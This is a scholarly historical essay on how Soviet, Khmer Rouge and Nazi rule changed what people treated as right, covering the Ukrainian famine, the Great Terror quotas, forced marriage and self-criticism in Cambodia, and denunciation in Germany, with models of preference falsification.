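Collectivisation merged most peasant holdings into *kolkhozes*, collective farms that delivered grain to the state at low prices. In Ukraine the state collected 464 million poods in 1930 (about 7.6 million tonnes) and 434 million in 1931. Lev Kopelev, a young communist from Kharkiv who later became a dissident and a scholar of German literature, looked up these figures decades later for his memoir. For 1932 the government lowered the target to 356 million and promised free trade in grain once farms had met it. By early October Ukraine had delivered only a quarter of the plan.

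The government responded with force. A law of 7 August 1932, which Stalin drafted himself, made theft of collective property punishable by death, or by ten years in a camp if there were mitigating circumstances. It called offenders "enemies of the people", a phrase Lenin's government had applied to a liberal party in 1917, although Kopelev (1980), in *Education of a True Believer*, believed the 1932 law was its first official use. In December the authorities blacklisted villages that fell behind on grain deliveries, stopped all trade with them and emptied their shops. A new passport system kept peasants out of the cities, and in January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop them leaving Ukraine in search of food. That summer a party speaker on the lower Volga said that grain collection taught the collective farmer to stop thinking of himself as the owner of grain.

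Kopelev was 20 when he went to the villages with a travelling newspaper that urged on the grain collectors. In his memoir, he describes searching for hidden grain while women wept, and telling himself that pity would be weakness. He was neither cruel nor stupid, and the memoir explains his reasoning.

The change began with hope. Kopelev compares the party to a church that promised paradise on earth, and he recalls his joy on hearing that the Stalingrad factory was making 120 tractors a day. He thought collective farms would feed the cities and free peasants from ignorance. When the grain did not arrive, people who trusted the plan concluded that somebody was hiding it, and almost everyone he knew talked of sabotage. A journal for village agitators told its readers in January 1933 that there was grain and that they had only to break the kulaks' resistance. Another journal accused peasants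 who had grain of starving themselves and their families to spread discontent. A person who believed this no longer saw a child's swollen stomach as evidence against the policy, and could even see it as evidence of the parents' malice.

In a passage of his memoir quoted in the blog post *When Mortals Say 'Ends Justify Means', Do Devils Smile* (2020), Kopelev describes how he dealt with his own doubts. He believed that the triumph of communism permitted lying, stealing and the destruction of "hundreds of thousands and even millions of people", and that anyone who hesitated was guilty of "intellectual squeamishness". He still felt that it was wrong to take a hungry family's food, but he had learned to regard the feeling as a defect in himself.

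The government also gave believers reasons to keep believing. "We believed, despite what we ourselves had seen, learned, experienced," Kopelev writes. When the government dismissed the Kharkiv party secretary, who had demanded the return of grain already paid to farm workers and had confiscated seed, Kopelev and his friends concluded that Moscow was punishing the guilty. Local leaders also seemed to be at fault because some villages starved while others ten or twenty kilometres away got by.

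He checked his memory against old newspapers, but he was writing as a dissident in late middle age who had come to condemn his younger self, and he may have made his earlier thinking seem tidier than it was. He had also sympathised with Trotsky's opposition in 1929, which gave him more reason than most to prove his loyalty. His account shows how an educated activist could take part in the searches, but not what the policemen or the hungry village poor who searched beside him were thinking.

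Historians still argue over whether Stalin intended the famine. Penner (1998) describes two camps. One treats the famine as an accident of failed policy and bad quotas. The other thinks the 1932 harvest was large enough to keep everyone alive and that the leadership starved people deliberately. The answer matters a great deal for judging Stalin but less for judging the collectors, because on either view they took food from people who did not have enough.

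### Pavlik Morozov and the return of the family

In September 1932 villagers found two brothers, Pavel and Fyodor Morozov, aged about 13 and 9, murdered in the woods near Gerasimovka, on the edge of western Siberia. *Informer 001*, in the London Review of Books, retells the story that newspapers soon printed. According to the newspapers, Pavel, or "Pavlik", had discovered that his father, the head of the village council, was helping kulaks. He denounced his father to the secret police and testified at the trial, and his father got ten years in a camp. The kulaks then killed both boys in revenge. A court had four people shot for the murders.

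Catriona Kelly, an Oxford historian who read the secret police file on the case, concludes in *Polychronicon 139* (Kelly, 2010) that Pavlik "almost certainly never" denounced his father. The local police first thought the killing arose from a family row, and officials blamed a kulak conspiracy only later. *Winning over the peasants*, the Irish Times' review of Kelly's book, mentions a possible quarrel over a horse harness and reports that perhaps one of the four people executed was guilty. The surviving evidence does not settle exactly what happened. Some children did inform on adults, whether or not Pavlik was one of them.

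Children wrote letters demanding vengeance on the murderers and promising to live up to Pavlik's example. The legend placed loyalty to the state above loyalty to a father, which most peasants would have found monstrous, but it did so by telling the story of a child's murder, a crime that horrified everybody. According to the University of Oxford's *Pavlik Morozov*, a web page about Kelly's research, people transferred their fears of ritual child murder from Jews to the kulaks in the case.

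By the mid-1930s the hero had become an embarrassment, because the government now wanted stronger families. It kept his cult but played down his radicalism. In 1920 the Soviet state had been the first to legalise abortion on request, and in the same month as his speech on communist morality Lenin described housework as a cause of women's servitude. Later laws made divorce very easy. The government began to reverse course in 1934, when it made sex between men a crime again. Newspapers then published a draft ban on abortion and printed letters from women who objected to it, often because they had one room and no space for another child. The government went ahead in June 1936 with a decree that banned abortion except on medical grounds, made divorce more expensive and harder to get, and paid bonuses to mothers of many children.

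Whether these laws made Soviet morality better or worse depends on one's views of abortion and divorce, which this report's standard, the ban on killing the innocent, does not address. The laws do show that Soviet morality under Stalin did not move steadily away from tradition. Some older villagers may have found the family law of 1936 closer to their own convictions than the law of 1926. But the state also broke up families while praising the family. In August 1937 the secret police received orders to send the wives of convicted "traitors to the motherland" to camps for five to eight years and to put their young children in orphanages.

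### Quotas for killing

In December 1934 a gunman killed Sergei Kirov, the party leader in Leningrad. Newspapers published lists of people executed in retaliation, and Kopelev recognised some of the names. He concluded at the time that terror was necessary, as he records in the Russian edition of his memoir, *И сотворил себе кумира* (2010). Weeks later the police arrested his cousin, and the district committee of the youth league expelled Kopelev as a secret Trotskyist. The secretary who ran the meeting had once drunk vodka and sung with him after a day of volunteer work on a building site. Now the secretary looked at him with weary distaste and told him that nobody believed him or would. Kopelev's younger brother got into trouble over a book attacking Trotsky, because Stalin's two co-authors on it had since fallen into disgrace.

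Being called a Trotskyist changed how people treated Kopelev, much as being called a kulak changed how they treated a farmer. Nobody at the meeting asked what he had done, and a man who had liked him was no longer expected to hear him out. The committee got through dozens of cases that day, and its members were tired. Each of them also knew that anyone who defended a Trotskyist would be suspected of being one.

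The largest operation of the Great Terror began with Order No. 00447, which Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police (the NKVD), signed on 30 July 1937. It targeted former kulaks, including those who had served their time in exile, as well as clergy, members of old political parties and common criminals. The order divided them into those to be shot and those to be sent to camps or prisons for eight to ten years, and it set every region a quota for each group. The Moscow region was to shoot 5,000 people and imprison 30,000. The national quotas were about 76,000 to be shot and 193,000 to be imprisoned. Boards of three officials sentenced people on the basis of their files, usually without seeing them, and there was no appeal.

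Regional police chiefs asked Moscow for higher limits, and Moscow usually agreed. By November 1938 the boards had condemned about 387,000 people to death under this order, five times the original figure. Separate operations against Poles, Germans and other nationalities accounted for most of the remaining executions of those two years. For police chiefs, killing had become a matter of meeting targets, like production in the planned economy. A chief with low numbers looked lazy or sympathetic to the enemy, and he could raise them by arresting people already listed in a card index from 1930.

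Because the order was secret, it is harder to say how far the public accepted this. Citizens saw the show trials of famous Bolsheviks and voted at factory meetings for the death penalty, but they did not vote for quotas. Officials told many families of the executed that their relative was serving "ten years without the right of correspondence". Like the false letters that German asylums sent to relatives, this lie suggests that the government did not trust people to approve. One Soviet memoirist, in a review in The New York Review of Books, recalls that the killing of old communists horrified him but did not seem unnatural, since Cromwell and the Jacobins had also turned on their own side. Most Soviet citizens had no such theory and may simply have been afraid.

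### What the earlier wars had already done

The wars and hunger before Stalin's rule had already affected what people would put up with, so comparing the Soviet Union of 1933 with the Russia of 1913 would blame him for earlier changes. It is fairer to compare the famine of 1932–33 with that of 1921–22, which killed about five million people. In 1921 the government admitted that people were starving and let the writer Maxim Gorky appeal to the world for help. By the following summer, American relief workers were feeding around ten million people a day. The government's own grain seizures had helped to cause the famine, and Lenin used the emergency to strip the churches of their valuables, but a young communist could still collect money for the hungry without disgracing himself. In 1933 the state denied that there was a famine, went on exporting grain and turned back the people who fled. So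 public norms, already damaged by 1921, got worse over the next ten years or so.

The party kept most of the old moral rules but taught that nobody could appeal to them against the party. Arendt thought that the Bolsheviks, unlike the Nazis, had never announced any new moral values, and she was partly right. Prosecutors at the show trials accused the defendants of murder, spying and sabotage, charges that would persuade only people who still thought murder and treason were wrong. Lenin's wicked peasant and the martyred Pavlik also relied on old moral feelings. But Lenin had told the youth league plainly that no moral rule stood above the class struggle, and Kopelev's generation took him to mean that everything was permitted for the cause.

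Kopelev encountered this principle again in 1945, when he was a Red Army propaganda officer in East Prussia and protested against the atrocities Soviet soldiers were committing there. Kirkus Reviews (1977) notes that he still believed noble ends justified ignoble means, and that he worried chiefly about what the atrocities would do to his own country. He was nevertheless charged with "bourgeois humanism" and "pity for the enemy", and spent most of the next nine years in prisons and camps. He eventually decided that he had deserved punishment, because he had spent years plundering peasants and lying to himself "in the name of historical necessity" (quoted in Gulag History's *Days and Lives*).

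## How did the Khmer Rouge change what Cambodians treated as right?

Before 1970 most Cambodians grew rice and practised Theravada Buddhism, whose first precept forbids killing. Villagers earned merit by giving food to monks, and many young men spent some time as monks themselves. Children deferred to parents and teachers. Each household worked its own fields, and parents chose whom their children married. According to Path and Kanavou's *Converts, not ideologues?* (2015), a study of notebooks left by Khmer Rouge cadres (officials and party workers), people also went to great lengths to avoid losing face or humiliating others in public.

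In *Cambodia 1975-1982*, the American historian Michael Vickery (1984) thought these bonds were weaker than they looked. He wrote that family ties beyond the household broke easily. People had no family names and kept no record of their ancestors, and villages did not deal with officials as a body, as Vietnamese villages did. In 1962, while teaching English in the country, Vickery visited Banteay Chhmar, a remote village with no temple or monks, where boys hunted lizards for dinner. He heard people mutter that they disliked city folk, particularly the officials' wives, who walked about in high heels with handkerchiefs to their noses. Villagers like these already resented Phnom Penh, the capital, before the revolution.

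War did further damage. From 1969, heavy American bombing pushed North Vietnamese troops deeper into Cambodia. In 1970 General Lon Nol overthrew the ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, who then allied himself with the Khmer Rouge. The five-year civil war that followed killed as many as 600,000 people, by the highest estimates. In the countryside that the Khmer Rouge controlled, neighbours were spying on one another well before 1975. A sixteen-year-old soldier who marched into Phnom Penh in April 1975 had lived through war since the age of eleven.

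### The measures of 1975

On the morning of 17 April 1975, Khmer Rouge troops entered Phnom Penh and ordered everyone to leave at once. The city held perhaps two million people, many of them refugees from the fighting. In *Truth, Representation and the Politics of Memory after Genocide* (2009), the anthropologist Alexander Hinton tells the story of Chlat, a student who walked out with his family. The roads were so crowded that they sometimes moved only a metre in two hours. Soldiers took his watch, his clothes and his diploma. They picked out his brother-in-law, a former army officer, and led him away, and he never came back. Chlat's grandfather died on the journey, and the family buried him beside the road.

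The new rulers called themselves *Angkar*, "the Organisation", and did not tell the public until September 1977 that they were a communist party led by Pol Pot. They abolished money, markets and courts, closed most schools and put people to work in cooperatives and on dams and canals. They told students, in one slogan, that the spade was their pen and the rice field their paper. Communal kitchens later replaced family meals.

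These measures ended many ordinary acts of goodness without any argument about right and wrong. A farmer's wife with no rice of her own could not feed a monk, lend to a neighbour or save the best piece of fish for her father. If she kept back food for him, she was now stealing from the collective.

Much of the evidence comes from the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a tribunal that the Cambodian government and the United Nations set up to try the surviving leaders. In one trial, 185 people gave evidence against Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, and Khieu Samphan, the head of state. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002 02* (2018) describes how the authorities in Tram Kak, a district in the south-west, gathered more than a hundred monks at one pagoda and made them give up their robes. They did the same to hundreds more across the district. Officials called monks "worms"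 and "leeches" and said that the Buddha was "only concrete". Villagers who had knelt to monks could now see them carrying earth like everyone else.

The Khmer Rouge also divided the population into "base people" from the countryside and "new people" from the towns. The label depended mostly on where a person had been living in April 1975, so a poor peasant who had fled to Phnom Penh to escape the bombing could be classed as a new person. The judges found that in Tram Kak, new people suffered most from hunger, overwork and sickness. Local cadres widely used the slogan "Keeping you is no gain, removing you is no loss". The slogan contained no accusation, not even that the person was an enemy, whereas officials in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had at least accused their victims of something.

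### Marriages arranged by the party

The party took over the parents' role in arranging marriages because it wanted the population to grow quickly. The ECCC judges found that this was a nationwide policy. Officials matched couples, sometimes strangers, and married them without their families or the traditional ceremony. The couple then had to sleep in an assigned place while militiamen watched to see whether they had intercourse. Those who did not faced re-education or threats of death. The judges found that both men and women had intercourse against their will.

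Parents had always arranged marriages, but the judges said that this custom rested on trust between parents and children, whereas people accepted the party's choice because they feared punishment. According to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on the ECCC* (2022), the judges held that the mental suffering was severe enough to make forced marriage a crime against humanity. Both defendants received life sentences. The human rights federation FIDH, in its statement *Cambodia*, called this the first judgment to punish anyone for the crime.

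Investigators had not expected to find this. The Phnom Penh Post's *Khmer Rouge tribunal turns to forced marriage* reports that when the tribunal began work, people thought sexual violence had been rare under the regime because its moral code was so strict. They changed their minds after victims came forward. The tribunal admitted 779 people as civil parties on this charge, 474 of whom had been forced to marry and the rest of whom were relatives. (These are the people who applied, so the figures do not show how common the practice was.)

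The strict sexual code and the forced marriages were part of the same policy, which gave Angkar control over sex and marriage and left parents and couples no say. Sex without Angkar's approval could be punished by death, and refusing sex it had approved was also dangerous. The Khmer Rouge were no more permissive about sex than Cambodian parents had been. When the regime fell in 1979, some couples separated immediately, while others stayed together and raised children.

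### Thought reform

Khmer Rouge cadres had to attend "lifestyle meetings" (*prachum chiveak-pheap*), at which they criticised themselves and one another. Path and Kanavou reconstruct the meetings from notebooks written mostly by party members and political commissars, the officers responsible for the troops' loyalty. The leaders had learned the practice from Stalin's and Mao's parties, and some had tried it as students in Paris in the 1950s.

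A cadre first had to answer a questionnaire about his whole life, including his class background, career, relatives and friends, and any contact with foreigners. The party sent members to candidates' villages to check their answers. After that, groups of three met every day after work, units of ten to twelve met weekly, and larger bodies met monthly or quarterly.

At each meeting the cadre confessed specific faults, with examples, under three headings: politics, "consciousness" and work assignment. His comrades then added any he had left out. He was not supposed to resent this, and the party treated silence or indifference as a sign of hostility. The group leader summed up what everyone had to correct and sent a report to the level above.

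The heading of "consciousness" covered any attachment a person still had to anything but the party. Comrade Din at the foreign ministry criticised himself for "attachment to family and private property". Another man blamed a poor cabbage crop on his lack of revolutionary vigilance, although there had been no fertiliser. A party member confessed that he still felt compassion for other cadres. He had hesitated to arrest a man in his unit whom the party had declared a traitor, because the two had worked and lived together for some time.

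During the Ukrainian famine, Lev Kopelev had called his own pity squeamishness, and the Soviet state later charged him with pity for the enemy. The Cambodian party routinely had its members accuse themselves of pity in front of colleagues. A man who confessed to it evidently still felt it, but he had also told his colleagues that he thought it a fault, and they would be watching him the next time there was somebody to arrest.

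The meetings became more dangerous in 1977, as the leadership purged the party and the fighting with Vietnam worsened. In December 1976 a soldier in Division 170, in the east, wrote in his life history that his family owned three hectares of land, that he coveted private property and that he sometimes yelled at comrades. Three months later the party expelled him, citing these admissions. Cadres therefore had good reason to conceal their faults, but concealment was also an offence. By the second half of the year they were accusing one another of playing chess, losing chickens, hiding bananas and wearing hats at meals. Path and Kanavou describe these meetings as witch-hunts, in which people denounced others to protect themselves.

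The notebooks also contain evidence that the programme was not working very well. In July 1977, more than two years after the victory, party members were still complaining that soldiers picked coconuts without permission and talked about life under the old governments.

### Children as spies and guards

At about eight, most children left their parents to live in groups under a few Khmer Rouge officials. The leaders thought children could be better revolutionaries than adults. The Open University's *Children and violence* quotes a contemporary description of the "Comrade Child" as "pure and unsullied by the corrupt past of the adults". Spy units known as *chhlop*, made up mainly of children, watched adults and reported on them. Some twelve-year-olds ran work camps.

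One woman remembered that a child who caught an adult stealing fruit could report him to the soldiers as an enemy. The soldiers would then bring a chair so that the child could reach the adult's head to beat it. This must have been shocking in a country where it was rude to contradict a teacher. The soldiers were in charge, since they brought the chair and could have sent the child away.

According to the Open University's course, children appeared even crueler than adults, and Cambodians were still somewhat afraid of children after 1979. These are adults' recollections, and a beating by a ten-year-old may have stayed in people's minds longer than one by a man of thirty because it broke two rules at once. It is also hard to say that the children's own morals regressed. A boy taken from home at eight had learned only part of the old code, and for the next few years he depended on the people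 who taught him the new one for approval, and perhaps for safety.

### Hinton on revenge, face and detachment

Marxist theory meant little to most peasants. In *Why Did They Kill?*, a book based on years of research in Cambodia, Hinton argues that the Khmer Rouge made the theory persuasive by combining it with ideas people already had. He compares the result to a palimpsest, a manuscript in which older writing shows through the new text.

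Hinton's main example is revenge. The Khmer word *kum* means a grudge that a person may hold for years before repaying the injury with something much worse. Haing Ngor, a survivor whom Hinton quotes, explains it as being punched and then shooting the attacker in the back five years later. Hinton calls this "a head for an eye". He connects it with face, since an insult lowers a person's standing and an equal blow in return may not restore it. In an extreme case, revenge might mean killing the offender's whole family.

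The party taught peasants that the rich and the Americans had injured them as a class. In one of its songs, the enemy's lackeys "owe us blood as hot as fire". The party also told cadres to destroy an enemy's relatives and associates along with the enemy, using a slogan about pulling up weeds by the roots. A villager whose child had died in the bombing could not reach the pilot, but could take revenge on a family from Phnom Penh that now lived nearby.

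Cambodians had long sought protection from powerful patrons and given them loyalty in return. Hinton links this patronage with suspicion, because when the leadership decided that a senior official was a traitor, everyone who had depended on him looked like a traitor too. Angkar also borrowed some religious language, claiming to be "clear-sighted" and all-seeing, much as Cambodians described the Buddha or a righteous king. Hinton thinks its leaders really believed they had found the key to history.

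Buddhist detachment was perhaps the idea most useful to the Khmer Rouge. A monk gives up his possessions, family life and sexual desire, and trains himself to watch his own thoughts. Path and Kanavou, following Hinton and the scholar of Buddhism Ian Harris, argue that this made self-criticism familiar to people who had never read Marx. Comrade Din's confession of attachment to his family would have made sense in a monastery. But a monk gives up attachments to end suffering, and he may not kill. The Khmer Rouge kept the discipline but dropped the precept against killing, which had limited how the discipline could be used.

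Hinton's theory explains the form of the violence better than its timing. Cambodians had known about *kum* for generations before the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities. Their culture also included the Buddhist teaching that hatred does not end through hatred, so the party had to choose which parts of the culture to use. Attempts to explain the Holocaust by old German antisemitism face the same difficulty.

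A founding member of the party went much further than Hinton in an interview in 2000. He blamed most of the killing on relatives of the war dead taking private revenge, and said that Pol Pot had not ordered it. Hinton accepts that revenge was an important motive but doubts that the leaders were ignorant or innocent. The ECCC findings on Tram Kak support him. Officials there began killing former soldiers and policemen of Lon Nol's government right after the victory. At least once after that, they received instructions not to harm officers ranked between second lieutenant and colonel. In 1977 they began arresting and killing people from the old army again, along with whole families. Relatives taking private revenge would be unlikely to spare these officers on instruction and then start killing again two years later.

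### Converts or captives?

Path and Kanavou conclude that Khmer Rouge cadres were converts. They follow the sociologists David Snow and Richard Machalek, who identify converts by how they talk. Converts retell their past as a time of error, explain everything by a single scheme and speak in their new role on all occasions. The cadres' notebooks are full of such talk, but people who talked in any other way risked arrest, so a frightened cadre would have said the same things as a sincere one. It is unsurprising that the notebooks contain so little private feeling, though Path and Kanavou find it astonishing, because cadres brought them to party meetings. One committee chairman wrote that some cadres had reformed "because of fear or coercion" and not voluntarily.

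The evidence of conversion is better for people who had joined early and by choice. Laurence Picq, a Frenchwoman who sympathised with the revolution, came to Phnom Penh in October 1975 with her husband, a foreign ministry official. She found that people she had known in Paris and Beijing now seemed to think in a very different way. Cadres who went abroad as diplomats left their children behind to show their trust in Angkar. They may have had no choice about this, but Picq's account also draws on years of living and working with them.

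Most Cambodians were neither cadres nor volunteers. The ECCC judges found that labourers at the Trapeang Thma dam in the north-west had no rest days, and that witnesses saw guards kill fellow workers. Between 20,000 and 40,000 people worked under similar conditions at another dam. We can learn almost nothing from their obedience about what they thought was right. It makes little sense to ask why a starving labourer did not protest, whereas it is fair to ask why so many Germans in 1935 gave up Jewish friends when they could usually have kept them without going to prison.

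Hinton's later conversations with Chlat about his elder brother, Sruon, give a rare view of how such people thought. In 1977 trucks came to their village to take people, mostly townspeople, to a "new village". Everyone suspected that they would be killed. Sruon had been ill and unable to work much, but nobody called his name. He told his family that he must have escaped because of good deeds he had done in the past. At eight that evening the village head knocked and told him to pack. Sruon asked Chlat to look after their father, picked up his youngest child to keep him out of the rain and mud, and went. The Khmer Rouge killed Sruon and the family who went with him. A few days later officials handed out the dead people's clothes in the village, and Chlat recognised his brother's.

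After two years of compulsory atheism, Sruon still attributed his luck to Buddhist merit, and on his last evening he thought first of his father, siblings and child. Nobody in the room objected when he left. Chlat suspected that a distant relative who spied for the Khmer Rouge had replaced his own name on the list with Sruon's. If Chlat was right, the relative behaved very badly, but he may have done so to save his own life rather than because he had learned a new morality.

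The evidence that people's morals really changed is strongest for committed party members, some of the young soldiers and the children whom the party brought up. For most other people, there is much better evidence that they were held captive than that they came to accept the party's morals. The Khmer Rouge themselves do not seem to have relied on persuasion, since "taken to be educated" commonly meant taken away and killed.

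### Did it depend on the zone?

In 1980 Vickery interviewed refugees in camps on the Thai border and concluded that their experiences had varied by place and time much more than Western newspapers suggested. More than 70 percent of the people in the main camp came from pre-war Phnom Penh or the north-west, so he looked for those from other regions. He thought that communists in the Eastern Zone, many of them veterans with old ties to Vietnam, had followed more humane policies, and that the country might have escaped much of the destruction if everyone had done the same. He called the usual picture of uniform horror the "Standard Total View". Karnavas, a lawyer who worked with him on the defence of the former foreign minister Ieng Sary, recalls in *Distrusting the Standard Total View* how mercilessly Vickery searched celebrated historians' books for unproven claims.

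Vickery did not claim that his sample was representative, and he admitted to being most interested in people whose stories differed from those in the press. Choosing witnesses this way would tend to exaggerate variation, but the historian Ben Kiernan found the same pattern among entirely different refugees. Kiernan's *Genocide and Resistance in Southeast Asia* tests a rosy account by one witness from the east. No other evidence supports the witness's memory of a three-day working week. There were some executions, people starved in one or two districts in 1975, and the authorities had defrocked the last monks by the end of 1976. Even so, Kiernan accepts that life in the east was different in 1975–76, and that 1977 was a turning point.

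The tribunal's judges found that party officials at every level carried out the same basic policies throughout the country, including forced labour, forced marriage and the killing of supposed enemies. This finding is at least partly compatible with Vickery's account, since two districts can have the same policies and very different death tolls.

Historians also disagree about who was responsible for the differences. Kiernan thinks the mass killing followed from Pol Pot's intentions, while the political scientist Steve Heder gives more weight to local officials who improvised and became increasingly murderous. Path and Kanavou take a position between the two, arguing that the leaders set the direction and demanded vigilance but let local cadres decide what counted as a crime, which could be as minor as wearing a hat at dinner.

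In 1978 the leadership destroyed the party organisation in the Eastern Zone. Its head, Sao Phim, killed himself in June, and the regime killed large numbers of soldiers and civilians from the zone. The comparatively mild treatment remembered by the refugees Vickery interviewed ended when the officials who had allowed it were replaced. The change came from the new officials' orders, not from any moral decline among the eastern peasants between 1976 and 1978.

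## Did beliefs change, or only words and conduct?

Historians can often find out what people did and said under these regimes, but it is harder to tell whether their beliefs changed. A frightened Khmer Rouge cadre and a sincere one said the same things at evening meetings. Germans who stayed away from Jewish shops in April 1933, and Soviet workers who voted for the death penalty at factory meetings, may also have been either converts or people hiding their disagreement. Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why the two are so easy to confuse.

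### Preference falsification and a ten-person example

A person's private preference, in Kuran's definition, is the position he would take in a secret ballot. His public preference is the one he declares when others can hear, and in preference falsification the two differ. Somebody deciding what to declare weighs his reputation against his integrity. Supporters of a party reward one another with company, help and a sense of importance, and the rewards grow with the party's support. But most people dislike saying what they do not believe, and dislike it more the further the statement is from their real opinion. Kuran adds the two together:

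V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Here x is the private position and y the public one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the benefit to reputation, and N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when x and y are equal. Kuran leaves out the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's statement has almost no effect on who governs. When nearly everyone seems to support the regime, even someone who detests it can gain more in R by supporting it publicly than they lose in N.

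Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following May the empress heard the name of the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini and asked who he was. By the end of January 1979 the Shah had gone into exile and Khomeini was about to take over. Kuran thinks many Iranians had turned against the Shah well before they said so, and that each was waiting for others to speak first.

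The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already explained this kind of waiting in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others he must see doing something before he will do it too. Suppose ten villagers at a meeting all think it wrong to deport a family. The first will object even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. The second will object only if at least one other person has, the third only if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first villager objects, then the second, then the third, until all ten have objected and a visitor would report that the whole village opposed the deportation.

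Now suppose the police arrest the first villager the night before. The second will speak only after one other person has, and the third only after two, so nobody speaks. A visitor would report that the village had no objection, although the nine people in the room think what they thought the day before.

The effect of an arrest depends heavily on whom the police take. If they take the person with a threshold of 5 instead, the five people with lower thresholds still speak, but the next one needs six voices and hears only five. If they take the person with a threshold of 9, everyone else speaks. A government can therefore get silence with few arrests, provided it finds the people who would speak first. In Granovetter's example, a crowd of 100 has thresholds from 0 to 99, and everybody ends up rioting. When he replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, only one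 person riots. He concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The example assumes that all ten villagers object in private, but nine people who approved of the deportation would have been just as quiet. Kuran also takes private preferences as given, so we cannot use his model to determine whether people in a particular country were hiding their opinions or had changed them. Over time, hiding opinions may lead to changes in them. The teaching site Living Economics, summarising his later work, explains that private opinion eventually moves against ideas that nobody is allowed to express, since people who never hear an idea may never think of it. A German born in 1925, for example, had few chances to hear an adult defend the Jews in public.

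Several kinds of evidence can help to tell conversion from silence, though each has a weakness:

- People who do more than the government demands may believe in it, but they may also be greedy or spiteful.
- A private diary can show what someone really thought, if he did not expect the police to read it. Few people keep diaries, and those who do are seldom typical.
- Officials and underground opponents wrote secret reports on public opinion, but their informants could pass on only what people dared to say aloud.
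- Anonymous answers would be ideal, but these dictatorships held no honest secret ballots, so historians have to use substitutes.
- When the threat lifts, people who were pretending can stop. They may also begin pretending to the new authorities, which is a difficulty with the surveys that the American occupiers carried out in Germany after 1945.

### What informants heard in Germany

The Nazi government had abolished free elections and the independent press, so it needed other ways to learn what people thought. The SD, the security service of the SS, had informants who listened in shops, trains and pubs, and during the war it sent the leadership regular digests of what they heard. The exiled Social Democrats kept collecting their smuggled reports until 1940. Because the SD wanted to find loyalty, or at least to explain its absence, while the Social Democrats wanted to find discontent, findings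 that appear in both sets of reports are more convincing than those that appear in only one.

Germans knew that they might be overheard. After the pogrom of November 1938, the Gestapo asked officials for details of the damage, the victims and the plunder, and also asked who had criticised the violence, where these people lived and exactly what they had said. Officials who answered were both measuring public opinion and helping the police to find critics, and anyone who suspected this had good reason to say nothing.

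The British historian Ian Kershaw used reports of this kind, mostly from Bavaria, in *Popular Opinion and Political Dissent in the Third Reich* (1983). He found a minority of fierce antisemites and a smaller minority who objected to persecution on principle. Most people were somewhere in between and cared more about wages, prices, the Church and later the war. Like Koonz, he found that they tended to dislike street violence but accept legal discrimination. During the deportations, they seem to have thought very little about the fate of the Jews. Kershaw argued that hatred drove the persecution that led to Auschwitz, and that widespread indifference helped it proceed.

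Fear alone does not explain this silence. In 1941 the Bavarian authorities ordered crucifixes removed from schools, and Catholics protested so strongly that the authorities backed down. There was no comparable protest when Jews were deported that autumn. The comparison is inexact because helping Jews was more dangerous than defending a crucifix, but it shows that Bavarians could still protest together about something they cared about.

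Otto Dov Kulka, an Israeli historian who studied the secret reports on Jews, thought "indifference" was too mild a word. He read the silence as passive complicity, because people knew a good deal and broadly accepted that the Jews should go. The reports can't settle whether he was right, because a man who said nothing about his deported neighbours may have been frightened, glad, ashamed or uninterested, and an informant could not tell which. The diary of Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish descent who survived the war in Dresden, suggests how much informants could miss. After the government made him wear a yellow star in 1941, some strangers shouted abuse at him and others quietly offered him sympathy.

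### Who informed on neighbours, and why

Denunciation is a better test of belief than silence, because most informers could have chosen not to inform. A 1937 law required civil servants to report threats to the state, and the party encouraged everyone else to do so, but ordinary Germans rarely got into trouble for failing to inform on a neighbour. The Gestapo relied on informers. Far Outliers' *Denunciations aid understaffed police* (2009), a blog extract from a history book, reports that 22 officials in Würzburg were responsible for a region of more than 840,000 people. Of the 84 cases of "race defilement" they investigated between 1933 and 1945, 45 began with a report from a member of the public.

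The sociologist Reinhard Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, sampled 825 cases from the surviving Gestapo files in Düsseldorf. Reports from the public started 213 of them (26 percent), more than any other source. The Gestapo's own observations and its paid or unpaid informants together accounted for 15 percent. Mann thought the real share of public reports was at least a third, because many tips reached the police through party offices and some files begin with a stock phrase that hides where the information came from.

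He then looked at why people had informed. In 37 percent of the 213 reports, the informer was trying to settle a private conflict, most often a quarrel between people in the same building. Loyalty to the regime seemed to be the motive in 24 percent. In the remaining 39 percent, he found no motive in the files.

In one of his cases, a caller told the Gestapo in July 1935 that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. The police found it inside the worker's sofa and arrested him and his wife. The caller was the wife's lover, who had written the leaflet and planted it to get rid of her husband. He had not expected the police to arrest her too, and he rang again to say the couple were innocent. He gave himself up when he realised the police would soon identify him, and a court sent him to prison for two and a half years.

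Whatever he thought of communism, the lover only needed to know what the police would do to a man who had such a leaflet in his sofa. Cases like his are good evidence that people understood the new rules and were willing to use them against others, but not that they believed in them. People can also act from both self-interest and belief. Someone who reported a Jewish neighbour to get his flat might have hesitated to do it to a neighbour he thought of as his own kind. Later critics complained that Mann's categories took too little account of racism.

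Denunciations in Düsseldorf rose from 1939, when Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, called for a national reporting service. They peaked in 1941 and fell steeply from 1942. This suggests that informers were not acting on settled convictions, which should not disappear so fast. However, many possible informers were away at the front by then, and others may have begun to wonder what would happen to informers if Germany lost.

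The article *Denunziation im Dritten Reich* (2001) calls it an oversimplification to conclude from the Gestapo files, as some historians have, that Germans policed themselves, because the proportion of cases that began with a denunciation does not measure how many people supported the regime. Only someone close to a couple is likely to know about their affair, so most such cases will begin with a tip even if few people are willing to give one. The 45 reports in Würzburg amounted to about one per 18,700 inhabitants over twelve years. Many cases were also trivial and ended in a warning. But the article does not claim that most Germans opposed the regime, and a low rate of informing does not prove that they did, since few Germans knew a Jew they could have informed on.

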